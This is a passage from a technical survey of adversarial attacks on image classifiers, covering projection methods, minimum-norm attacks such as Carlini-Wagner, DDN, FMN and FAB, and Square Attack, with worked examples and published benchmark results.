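Wong and colleagues had needed a radius of 0.1, twenty times larger, to bring such a network down to 3%. The approximation was also slower. On CIFAR-10, each iteration of the exact method was five to seven times faster than a Sinkhorn iteration, and an exact projection took less than a tenth of the time of either approximate one. Frank-Wolfe iterations were two to three times faster still, but their results in the table were 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points worse.

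The effect was just as large on a defended model. Wong and colleagues had reported 76% accuracy at radius 0.1 for a CIFAR-10 model trained with their attack. When Wu and colleagues tested a released model of this kind at radius 0.005, its accuracy was at least 81% under projected Sinkhorn but only 42.2% under PGD with exact projection.

### How much of the gap is due to projection?

The projection probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because the attacks in the table also took different steps. The Sinkhorn versions moved along the sign of the gradient, while the exact version used the gradient itself, divided by its largest entry.

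Hu and colleagues kept an approximate Sinkhorn projection but replaced the sign steps with longer steps along the gradient. On an undefended MNIST network, this reduced the average radius needed to cause an error from 0.460 to 0.135. Better steps would therefore have closed some of the 62-point gap between the exact attack and the better Sinkhorn version. The 400-pixel test is cleaner evidence against the approximate projection because it involves no attack.

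The box constraint also complicates the comparison. Clipping can only shrink a perturbation under an ℓp norm, but under the Wasserstein distance it removes mass from the image and may move the result further from the unperturbed image. Hu and colleagues found that clipping pushed the results of their stronger attacks over budget by 50% on average. The original attack rarely exceeded its budget after clipping because it often used less than half of that budget.

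They solved this by adding the pixel limit to the Sinkhorn projection. Attacking the MNIST test set then took 78 minutes instead of 34, but starting each projection from the previous solution reduced that to 38. Wu and colleagues correct the plan once at the end, using a slower solver that limits the mass each pixel can receive. This correction weakens the attack, raising CIFAR-10 accuracy under exact projection at radius 0.005 from 0.2% to the 3.4% in the table. They did not apply the pixel limit to projected Sinkhorn, which gives it an advantage in the table.

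The final correction can also fail badly. On an MNIST model trained against projected Sinkhorn, accuracy under the corrected Frank-Wolfe attack rose from 4.8% at radius 0.1 to 39.6% at radius 0.5, a clear sign that the attack was failing. Under PGD with exact projection, accuracy was about 1% at every radius.

### A weighted quadratic norm

Bisection is also useful when the allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid, as in the attack that Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) present in *Frame the adversary*. They measure a perturbation by √(δᵀMδ), where M is a positive definite matrix that makes some patterns of change count more than others. They build M from Gabor frames, which are large overlapping sets of short wave patterns, and give less weight to patterns that overlap heavily with the rest.

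To project δ, they minimise ½‖δ′ − δ‖2² + λ(δ′ᵀMδ′ − ε²). Setting the derivative to zero gives (I + 2λM)δ′ = δ, and hence

δ′ = (I + 2λM)⁻¹δ.

The norm of δ′ falls steadily as λ rises, so bisection finds the value at which it equals ε.

With M = diag(4, 1), a change to the first coordinate counts twice as much as the same change to the second. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the proposed perturbation is (0.15, 0.16), whose weighted norm is √(4·0.15² + 0.16²) = 0.34. The projection divides the first coordinate by 1 + 8λ and the second by 1 + 2λ:

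| λ | δ′ | Weighted norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.15, 0.16) | 0.34 |
| 1 | (0.017, 0.053) | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | (0.03, 0.08) | 0.1 |

The first midpoint is the exact answer here, but most cases take more halvings. Rescaling the whole perturbation would give (0.044, 0.047), which is further from the proposal because it shrinks both coordinates by the same factor.

For images, Kouni and colleagues apply the inverse matrix once to the rows and once to the columns. If μ_i and μ_j are eigenvalues of M, this divides the corresponding component of the perturbation by (1 + 2λμ_i)(1 + 2λμ_j). Finding the nearest point under their two-dimensional norm requires dividing by 1 + 2λμ_iμ_j instead. Their formula can return a point on the edge of the budget, but generally not the nearest one. The attack also clips to the box at the end, which can increase the weighted norm when M isn't diagonal.

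Kouni and colleagues compared the attack with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, and with a version of PGD that works on Fourier frequencies. They did not include plain PGD. Both comparison attacks had ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour images in 100 classes. The table shows how often perturbations made on one model fooled a different one.

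| Models | Kouni and colleagues | AutoAttack | Fourier PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undefended | 74.5% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, robust | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100, undefended | 96.5% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, robust | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |

The new attack and AutoAttack did about equally well on the models used to make the perturbations. The new attack took 20 steps and much less time than AutoAttack. It was moderately slower than Fourier PGD because of the matrix operations, while the bisection added almost no time.

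The large leads in the table depend on how Kouni and colleagues matched the budgets. They gave the ellipsoid the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball, but sets of equal volume can extend very different distances from their centers. In two dimensions, an ellipse with half-axes of 1 and 0.01 has the same area as a circle of radius 0.1 but extends ten times as far. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, even an ℓ2 ball with the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 has a radius of about 0.84, well above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

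Doubling the budgets raised AutoAttack's success rate on the robust CIFAR-100 models from 44.4% to 64.9%, while the new attack's fell slightly, from 85.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the new attack's smaller budget was already large. A plain ℓ2 attack with the same volume would have helped separate the effect of the wave patterns from the effect of allowing larger perturbations.

### Learned perceptual distance

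In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) measure distance with LPIPS, which passes both images through a neural network and takes the Euclidean distance between their normalised internal activations. The set of images within a given LPIPS distance of the original isn't convex, and exact projection onto it is impractical.

Their stronger attack maximises

margin loss − λ·max(0, d(x, x + δ) − ε),

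where the margin loss is the highest wrong class's score minus the correct one's, and d is the LPIPS distance. The penalty is zero within the budget. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and runs five rounds of gradient steps, multiplying λ by ten after each round that ends outside the budget. If the final image is still outside, the attack must bring it back, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. One uses bisection along the straight line to the original image, which takes 11 forward passes. The other uses Newton's method to follow the gradient of the distance back to the bound, usually in two or three steps.

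Neither method was always better. On a perceptually trained ImageNet model, with distances from a separate network, AlexNet, accuracy was 4.2% after bisection and 2.4% after Newton's method. With distances from the attacked model's own activations, the figures were 39.6% and 53.8%, so a poor choice can overstate accuracy under attack by 14 points. The whole attack also takes much more computation than PGD. Five rounds of 40 steps take about 1,000 passes through the two networks, compared with 80 for 40 steps of PGD.

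LPIPS only approximates what people see. Across several kinds of attack, LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet correlated strongly with how often people noticed a change (r = 0.94). But at the same LPIPS bound of 0.5, participants judged 27% of image pairs from the penalty attack to be different, and only 9% of those from a perceptual version of PGD. *R-LPIPS* (2023) repeats both attacks with a distance trained to resist adversarial perturbations, and reports a significant drop in the perceptually trained model's accuracy. The drop is hard to interpret because the same numerical bound can allow larger changes under one learned distance than under another.

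## Searching for the smallest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack has no preset budget, which projection requires. Its constraint is that the model must make an error, and no formula gives the nearest input that a deep network misclassifies. For this reason, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, call the fixed-budget problem easier than the minimum-norm problem. Early minimum-norm attacks replaced the constraint with a penalty. Many later ones run a projected attack whose budget changes at every step.

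### A penalty and the search for its weight

The best-known penalty attack is the one that Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In its untargeted form, it minimises

‖δ‖2² + c·max(M(x + δ), 0),

where M is the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The first term favours small perturbations and the second favours errors. The weight c decides how much length the attack will accept for a given drop in the margin.

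Suppose that M = 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂. The margin falls fastest in the direction (3, 4), by 5 per unit of Euclidean length, so the boundary between the classes is 0.2 away. Until it reaches the boundary, a perturbation of length t in that direction gives an objective of t² + c(1 − 5t), which is smallest at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack stops at 0.1, halfway to the boundary, and the model still classifies the input correctly. The attack reaches the boundary only if c is at least 0.08.

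Nobody knows this threshold in advance for a real image, so the attack runs repeatedly, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. If c is very high, the first steps go wherever the margin falls fastest, regardless of distance, and the attack ends with a larger perturbation than necessary. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger perturbations.

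Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, which comes to 200,000 steps, or 400,000 queries, for a single image. They could have skipped most of these steps, since 92% of the time their optimiser came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000.

They used the margin because cross-entropy worked badly with a fixed weight. The cross-entropy gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ around the original images and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial examples, so a weight large enough to start the attack is far too large near the decision boundary. The ℓ∞ norm causes a different problem because it penalises only the largest change. When two coordinates of the perturbation are almost equally large, gradient descent alternates between them, shrinking one while the other grows.

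To satisfy the box constraint, the attack optimises a new variable w and sets x + δ = (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step worked about as well. On MNIST with the margin loss, the average perturbation norm was 3.47 using w and 3.41 using clipping.

Rounding matters more when searching for the smallest perturbation than in fixed-budget attacks. A minimal perturbation only just moves the image across the decision boundary, so rounding pixel values to the 256 levels of an image file can move it back. Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by changing one pixel value at a time until the model misclassified the image again.

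### Separating direction from length

The right weight differs greatly between images. When Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, the best values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no weight. It keeps a radius ε, and each step does the following:

1. Multiply ε by 1.05 if the model classifies the current input correctly, or by 0.95 if it doesn't.
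2. Move δ a distance α along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
3. Rescale δ to length exactly ε, and clip x + δ to the box.

The gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, and the model's last prediction determines its length. The radius starts at 1. Multiplying it by 0.95 at each step can shrink it to about 0.006 in 100 steps, roughly the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

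A five-step example shows both parts. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is M = 1.07 − δ₁ − 0.5·δ₁δ₂. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss points in the opposite direction to the margin's gradient. For simplicity, α stays at 1 and there is no box constraint.

| Step | Radius ε | δ after rescaling | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | (1.050, 0) | 0.020 | correct |
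| 2 | 1.103 | (1.072, 0.257) | −0.140 | wrong |
| 3 | 1.047 | (0.989, 0.344) | −0.089 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.995 | (0.929, 0.356) | −0.025 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.945 | (0.881, 0.343) | 0.038 | correct |

At the original input, the gradient points along the first coordinate, and the boundary is 1.07 away in that direction. From step 2 onwards, the second coordinate contributes too, and the attack finds a misclassified input at a distance of 0.995. The true minimum is 0.976. Shrinking the radius by 5% and then growing it by 5% multiplies it by 0.9975, which gives 0.9925, slightly below the last successful radius. Once the direction has settled, DDN approaches the boundary through many such pairs of steps.

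Rony and colleagues compared the two attacks on undefended networks. The table gives the mean ℓ2 norm of the successful perturbations. In the full search, the Carlini-Wagner attack tried nine weights with up to 10,000 steps each.

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner, full search | Gradients per image in the full search | Carlini-Wagner, at most 100 steps | DDN, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 54,007 | 1.592 | 1.456 |
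| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.173 | 0.150 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 21,309 | 0.986 | 0.383 |

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the full search took over 35 hours and DDN took less than ten minutes. DDN failed on 0.4% of the photographs, but succeeded on all of them when run for 300 steps.

The attacks also complement each other. On the robust MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, accuracy was 73.0% under the full Carlini-Wagner search and 69.9% under 1,000 steps of DDN. Using the smallest perturbation that Carlini-Wagner, DDN or DeepFool found for each image lowered accuracy to 67.3%.

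### The distance to a linear boundary

DDN's starting radius of 1 is arbitrary. If the boundary is 0.2 away, DDN has to shrink its radius 33 times before the radius falls below that distance. The margin and its gradient give a much better first guess.

Suppose that the margin is linear, M(x + δ) = m − g·δ, with m positive. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary solves

minimise ‖δ‖p subject to g·δ = m.

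Hölder's inequality gives g·δ ≤ ‖g‖q·‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm with index q is called the dual of the norm with index p. No perturbation shorter than m/‖g‖q can therefore reach the boundary. The steepest step under each norm turns the inequality into an equality, so a perturbation of exactly this length does reach it:

distance = m/‖g‖q.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's. With a margin of 1 and g = (3, 4), the distances are:

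| Norm of δ | Dual norm of g | Distance | Nearest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 0.2 | (0.12, 0.16) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1/7, about 0.143 | (0.143, 0.143) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0, 0.25) |

All three perturbations lower the margin by exactly 1. For a deep network, the formula gives only an estimate because the gradient changes as the input changes. The formula also does not include the box constraint.

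### FMN and its moving ball

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) combines this estimate with DDN's changing radius and ordinary projection. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, designed it to work under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. In pseudocode, leaving out the special treatment of ℓ0:

```
δ ← 0; best ← none
for k = 1 to K:
    m ← margin at x + δ
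    g ← gradient of the margin with respect to δ
    if m < 0:
        best ← the smaller of best and δ
        ε ← min(ε·(1 − γ), ‖best‖p)
    else if best = none:
        ε ← ‖δ‖p + m/‖g‖q
    else:
        ε ← ε·(1 + γ)
    δ ← δ − α·g/‖g‖₂
    δ ← project δ onto the ℓp ball of radius ε
    clip x + δ to the box
    reduce α and γ
return best
```

Until it finds an error, FMN sets the radius to the current norm plus the estimated remaining distance. In the linear example, this gives exactly the right radius under ℓ2, 0.2, at the first step. After the first error, the radius shrinks and grows as in DDN, but γ falls towards zero along a cosine curve, so the swings around the boundary die out.

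DDN always rescales δ to length ε, even when δ is shorter, whereas FMN leaves δ unchanged if it is already inside the ball. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling stops an attack from exploring, especially under sparse norms. FMN's ℓ1 projection is approximate, and Croce and Hein criticised this kind of projection in earlier attacks.

### FAB and the flattened boundary

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. FAB does not use a perturbation radius. At each step, it approximates the decision boundary with a hyperplane and projects onto it.

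Around the current point, FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and each other class by a hyperplane, and uses the dual-norm formula to choose the nearest hyperplane. It then finds the closest point that lies both on this hyperplane and in the box. In the linear example, suppose x = (0.5, 0.9), so the second coordinate can rise by only 0.1. Without the box, the nearest boundary point under ℓ2 is at δ = (0.12, 0.16). DeepFool, an older attack of the same type, would clip this to (0.12, 0.1), which leaves a margin of 0.24, so the point is still classified correctly. Exact projection onto the part of the hyperplane inside the box gives δ = (0.2, 0.1), which reaches the boundary with a norm of 0.224. This projection, like exact ℓ1 projection, takes about as long as sorting the coordinates.

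Repeating this from the latest point would find the boundary quickly but might drift away from the original image. FAB therefore also projects the original image onto the same hyperplane and mixes the two results, usually giving the second a weight of at most 10%. It overshoots by a few per cent to make sure it crosses the boundary. Each time the classifier gets the perturbed image wrong, FAB records the perturbation, shrinks it by a tenth and continues from there. At the end, it uses three more forward passes to refine the best perturbation along the line back to the original image.

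These additions matter most on robust models. On Rony and colleagues' undefended ImageNet network, DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.266, smaller than the 0.319 that DDN reached with 1,000 steps. But on the robust MNIST network, DeepFool's successful perturbations had a mean norm of 4.96, compared with 1.84 for DDN.

FAB also gives the same result if every class score is multiplied by a constant, because the constant cancels in the distance formula. Such scaling can make PGD with cross-entropy fail completely. On one CIFAR-10 defence with very large scores, PGD left 90.2% robust accuracy and FAB left 0.3%. Dividing the scores by a million and choosing a better step size reduced robust accuracy under PGD to 2.5%.

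FAB needs a gradient for every class, which is slow with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A targeted version considers only one alternative class per run.

### Finding the boundary from labels alone

An attack with access only to predicted labels cannot compute a margin or gradient, but it can find the boundary by bisection. HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, *HopSkipJumpAttack*, 2019) starts from any misclassified input. *Back in Black* (2021) describes one way to get such an input, by adding random noise to the original until the label changes. The attack queries the midpoint between the two inputs, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats until it has a misclassified point just beyond the boundary. It then adds many small random vectors to this point and queries the label each time. Averaging the vectors, with a minus sign for those that restore the correct label, gives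 an estimate of the direction in which the margin falls fastest. The attack steps in that direction, deeper into the misclassified region, and bisects towards the original again, usually ending closer to it than before. *PopSkipJump* (2021) gives the width at which bisection stops as d^(−3/2) times the distance to the original, which takes about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. The attack uses most of its queries to estimate the direction.

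### FMN's results

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives the median perturbation size after 1,000 forward passes on the CIFAR-10 network that Rony and colleagues trained with DDN. The first number in each cell uses the best single setting for all images, and the second uses the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image. B&B starts from a misclassified point and moves along the decision boundary.

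| Norm | Carlini-Wagner | B&B | FAB | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | – | 32 / 13 | – | – | 16 / 14 |
| ℓ1 | – | 17.1 / 8.6 | 20.5 / 8.8 | – | 9.5 / 8.3 |
| ℓ2 | 0.99 / 0.91 | 1.10 / 0.91 | 1.06 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| ℓ∞ | – | 0.029 / 0.024 | 0.029 / 0.025 | – | 0.024 / 0.024 |

The attacks perform almost equally on this network when each image gets its own setting. When all images must share one setting, FMN leads by a wide margin under ℓ0 and ℓ1. That lead still matters because few evaluations can run an attack 16 times per image, but it reflects FMN's reliability more than the best perturbation it can find.

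FMN did worse than other attacks on some robust MNIST models. On one of them, the median ℓ2 perturbation was 1.15 for DDN and 1.56 for FMN when each attack used a single setting. On the network from Mądry and colleagues, the median ℓ∞ perturbation was 0.336 for B&B and 0.357 for FMN. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images disrupt FMN's first steps.

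FMN converged quickly, coming within 10% of its final perturbation size in 100 forward passes or fewer in 43 of 56 combinations of norm, model and goal (targeted or untargeted). This measure compares each attack with its own final result, so an attack that gets stuck early also looks fast. Time per pass is a cleaner comparison. Under ℓ∞ on the CIFAR-10 network in the table, each pass took 30 milliseconds for FMN, 63 for B&B and 110 for FAB. Under ℓ2, DDN and FMN took almost the same time per pass.

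Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD at fixed budgets on two undefended ImageNet networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. The table shows success rates.

| Budget | PGD, ResNet-18 | FMN, ResNet-18 | PGD, VGG-16 | FMN, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, ε = 1 | 31.4% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.15 | 61.7% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.0004 | 51.0% | 55.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

FMN matched or beat PGD in every comparison, but PGD was a weak baseline. It used a fixed step size, chosen from six values on 20 images, while FMN's steps shrank during the run. The ℓ∞ budget is also about a tenth of the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent.

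### Tuning FMN

FMN with its original settings is a weaker attack than Auto-PGD on robust models. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025) ran both attacks under ℓ∞ on nine robust CIFAR-10 models. At ε = 8/255, the better of two Auto-PGD versions left robust accuracy 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points lower than FMN did on every model.

Mura and colleagues then made FMN's parts interchangeable. They combined three losses, three optimisers and two rules for reducing the step size into twelve configurations, and replaced FMN's ℓ2-normalised step with the sign step. For each model and configuration, they chose the remaining settings by Bayesian optimisation. This involves testing some settings, fitting a statistical model that predicts the median perturbation from them, and using the predictions to choose what to test next.

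The best of the three top-ranked configurations lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 to 3.9 points compared with the original FMN. It also beat the better Auto-PGD version on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, by 0.1 to 1.4 points, and on all three ImageNet models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The CIFAR-10 comparison slightly favors FMN, because FMN's result is the best of three attacks on the test images and Auto-PGD's is the best of two. With only the configuration that ranked first during tuning, FMN wins on four CIFAR-10 models, loses on four and ties on one.

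The most successful loss was the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Dividing by this gap makes the loss insensitive to the scale of the scores, so the same step sizes suit more models. Ordinary gradient descent with this loss and a cosine schedule ranked first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 models. This configuration is close to the original FMN, which suggests that much of the gain came from the loss and better step sizes.

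Tuning one configuration took 263 seconds on a batch of 128 images, so all twelve would take about 50 minutes for each new model. The tuned attack then takes about five seconds per batch to measure the whole robustness curve. Auto-PGD took 18 to 20 seconds when a binary search over ε turned it into a minimum-norm attack, but required no tuning.

### Auto-PGD with a moving radius

Scionis and colleagues replaced Auto-PGD's fixed radius with an adjustable one. Their attack, APGD-min, sets the first radius with the dual-norm estimate, then shrinks the radius after a success and grows it after a failure, much as FMN does.

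Auto-PGD ties its step size to ε, so when the radius changes, APGD-min scales the step size by the same factor. Otherwise, steps sized for the first radius would soon be too long as the radius shrinks. The attack still halves the step size at checkpoints, but it then returns to its best adversarial example instead of the point with the highest loss. The ℓ1 version keeps Auto-PGD's sparse steps and exact projection, which FMN lacks.

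Scionis and colleagues don't directly compare APGD-min with FMN, but their ensembles provide indirect evidence. They built these by repeatedly adding whichever attack improved the results most per query. In the smallest of these, APGD-min received 2,900 of the 4,000 queries under ℓ1 and 3,200 under ℓ∞.

### One budget or every budget

A minimum-norm attack measures robust accuracy at every ε in one run, so nobody has to choose the budget beforehand. Croce and Hein compared 100 restarts of FAB with 100 restarts of PGD at five budgets on CIFAR-10. FAB took 12,093 seconds for all five under each norm. PGD took 31,900 under ℓ∞ or ℓ2 and 70,110 under ℓ1, because it had to run again for each budget. (PGD could save some of that time by skipping images that it had already broken at a smaller budget.) Averaged over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, FAB also left lower robust accuracy:

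| Norm | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 46.1% | 45.5% |
| ℓ2 | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| ℓ1 | 49.5% | 29.5% |

Part of the gap under ℓ2 and ℓ1 comes from an MNIST model with masked gradients, on which PGD failed badly.

If only one budget matters, though, a minimum-norm attack wastes queries. Suppose ε is 0.031. For an image that the attack can break at 0.001, every step after the first success within the budget only shrinks a perturbation that is already small enough. For an image whose smallest adversarial perturbation is 0.08, the attack uses much of its run searching at radii above ε. A fixed-budget attack stops at the first success and otherwise takes all its steps inside the ε-ball.

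Croce and Hein's own results on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes fit this argument. PGD did best in 13 of 15 combinations of model and budget under ℓ∞, and in 14 of 15 under ℓ2, though the average differences were small, at 0.9 and 1.5 points. Under ℓ1, FAB did best in 12 of 15.

Scionis and colleagues found a similar split between norms. Across 13 models at the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack left robust accuracy 0.2 points lower on average than their strongest minimum-norm ensemble, although it used at most 6,691 queries per image and the ensemble was allowed 12,000. Under ℓ2, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, by 1.5 points on average. One of AutoAttack's four attacks, FAB, is itself a minimum-norm method, so this is not a pure comparison of fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. Still, these results suggest that concentrating on one budget helps most under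 ℓ∞, and that the benefit is small even there.

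## Attacks used under a norm they were not built for

Rescaling the output of a good ℓ∞ attack does not turn it into a good ℓ1 attack. Suppose the linear example from the previous section has a margin of 1, a gradient of (3, 4) and an ℓ1 budget of 0.25. The best ℓ∞ perturbation moves both coordinates by the same amount. Shrinking it to fit the ℓ1 budget gives (0.125, 0.125), which lowers the margin by 0.875, so the model still classifies the input correctly. With the same budget, an ℓ1 attack changes only the second coordinate, giving (0, 0.25), which lowers the margin by 1 and reaches the decision boundary.

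With more coordinates, the shortfall can be much larger. Under an ℓ1 budget of ε, the shrunken ℓ∞ perturbation changes each of d coordinates by ε/d and lowers the margin by ε times the average absolute gradient. Putting the whole budget into the coordinate with the largest absolute gradient lowers the margin by ε times that value, if the box constraint allows a change that large. If the 3,072 gradient values of a CIFAR-10 image followed a normal distribution, the average absolute value would be about a fifth of the largest. Under an ℓ2 budget, the shrunken perturbation would keep about 80% of the best possible effect for the same gradient. Both fractions are smaller when a few coordinates dominate the gradient.

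Even under ℓ2, an attack scaled down to fit the norm bound can fail almost completely. SignHunter is a black-box attack designed for ℓ∞, and its ℓ2 version always moves every value up or down by ε/√d. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, SignHunter can move each pixel by 2.5/28, or 0.089. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) ran it on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks. That network keeps about 88% accuracy even when an attack may move every pixel by 0.3, so uniform changes of 0.089 were unlikely to fool it. The table gives robust accuracy under ℓ2, with 10,000 queries per image for the black-box attacks.

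| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| PGD, 100 restarts (white-box) | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

The norm doesn't explain the whole gap between SignHunter and Square Attack. SimBA and Bandits work directly under ℓ2 and still do much worse than Square Attack, and masked gradients weaken PGD on this network. But someone who ran only SignHunter would have concluded that the network was almost immune to ℓ2 perturbations.

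### Square Attack

Square Attack is a random search. It proposes a random change to the current perturbed image, runs the model once, and keeps the change if the margin falls. It uses the model's scores but no gradients. Under ℓ∞, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, and a random sign for each colour channel. Add 2ε or −2ε to all the values of that channel inside the square.
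3. Clip to the budget and the box. Every value in the square is now at its upper or lower limit, wherever it was before.
4. Run the model, and keep the new image if the margin is lower.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model makes an error or the queries run out. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, for the same reason that gradient methods reduce their step size during a run. If the first squares each cover 80% of a 32×32 image, their width falls from 29 pixels to 2 over the schedule's eight halvings of the area.

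Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters at every position in the image. A change affects a filter's output most when it covers the filter's whole patch. A 6×6 square of changed pixels fully covers a 3×3 filter at 16 positions, whereas a 3×12 rectangle with the same area does so at only 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the idea on an undefended ImageNet network with ε = 0.05. Square Attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 93 when it used rectangles and 339 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random. Starting from random values instead of stripes raised Square Attack's average from 73 to 91.

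Square Attack needs no gradients, so it also works on models whose robustness PGD overestimates. On one MNIST defence with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 70.6% after a single PGD run and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts. One run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries, reduced it to 2.6%.

The ℓ2 version needs a different step because the coordinates share one budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues choose two windows at random, erase the perturbation in one and give its budget to the other. If the windows don't overlap and their perturbations have ℓ2 norms of 0.3 and 0.4, the remaining perturbation can have a norm of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. It can also use any budget that earlier clipping left unused. The new pattern inside the window has two strong centres of opposite sign that fade outwards, which imitates the concentrated perturbations that ℓ2 attacks tend to produce.

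### Redesigning it for ℓ1

Croce and Hein first built an ℓ1 version by replacing every ℓ2 norm in this procedure with an ℓ1 norm. In the example, the enlarged window would receive the sum of the two windows' ℓ1 norms. They kept the final clipping to the box, and the attack performed poorly. They suspect the cause is the complicated shape of the feasible set, where clipping wastes much of an ℓ1 budget.

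The ℓ1 version therefore changes the projection too. After each exchange between windows, it multiplies the candidate perturbation by three and applies the exact ℓ1 projection. The candidate was already within the ℓ1 budget, but tripling it before projecting makes the perturbation sparser. Suppose the candidate is (0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05), the budget is 0.4 and the box leaves enough room. Projecting this candidate directly would change nothing. Tripling it gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.15, 0.15), and the projection then subtracts 0.25 from each value and sets the negative ones to zero. The result is (0.35, 0.05, 0, 0), which uses the same budget on two coordinates instead of four.

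### The ℓ1 comparison

Croce and Hein compared this attack with two others on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ1 budget of 12. The Pointwise Attack was designed for ℓ0. It starts from a noisy image that the model gets wrong and moves values back towards the original, one at a time, as long as the model stays wrong. Tramèr and Boneh, and later Maini and colleagues, had used it as an ℓ1 attack because nothing better was available.

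The third attack, ZO-ADMM, estimates gradients from queries and looks for the smallest perturbation. Its developers had published ℓ1 results only on MNIST. No ℓ1 code was available, so Croce and Hein adapted the ℓ2 code, following the original paper, and tuned its parameters. They allowed ZO-ADMM and Square Attack 5,000 queries per image each, but do not give a query limit for the Pointwise Attack.

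The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 images for six of the twelve models.

| Model | No attack | ZO-ADMM | Pointwise | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with ℓ1-Auto-PGD | 87.1% | 86.3% | 79.7% | 71.8% |
| AVG (three norms) | 84.6% | 81.3% | 77.4% | 68.4% |
| Rice and colleagues (ℓ2) | 89.1% | 85.9% | 70.5% | 50.3% |
| Xu and Yang (ℓ∞) | 83.8% | 66.0% | 57.0% | 32.0% |
| Engstrom and colleagues (ℓ∞) | 88.7% | 69.3% | 57.6% | 28.0% |
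| Xiao and colleagues (masked gradients) | 79.4% | 78.5% | 36.2% | 20.2% |

Square Attack did best on all twelve models, beating the Pointwise Attack by 7.9 to 29.6 percentage points. Every success within the budget is a real adversarial example, so Square Attack was the most useful of the three attacks, as Croce and Hein ran them, for measuring the ℓ1 robustness of these models.

An ℓ0 attack minimizes the number of values it changes, so it favors changing 15 values by their full range of 1 over changing 30 values by 0.4. But the first perturbation has an ℓ1 norm of 15, which exceeds the budget, while the second has a norm of 12, which just fits. The Pointwise Attack may therefore fail under the ℓ1 budget on images where it found a good ℓ0 perturbation. A comparison under ℓ0, or one with equal numbers of queries, could rank the attacks differently, so this result doesn't show that random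 squares are a better search method than the other two.

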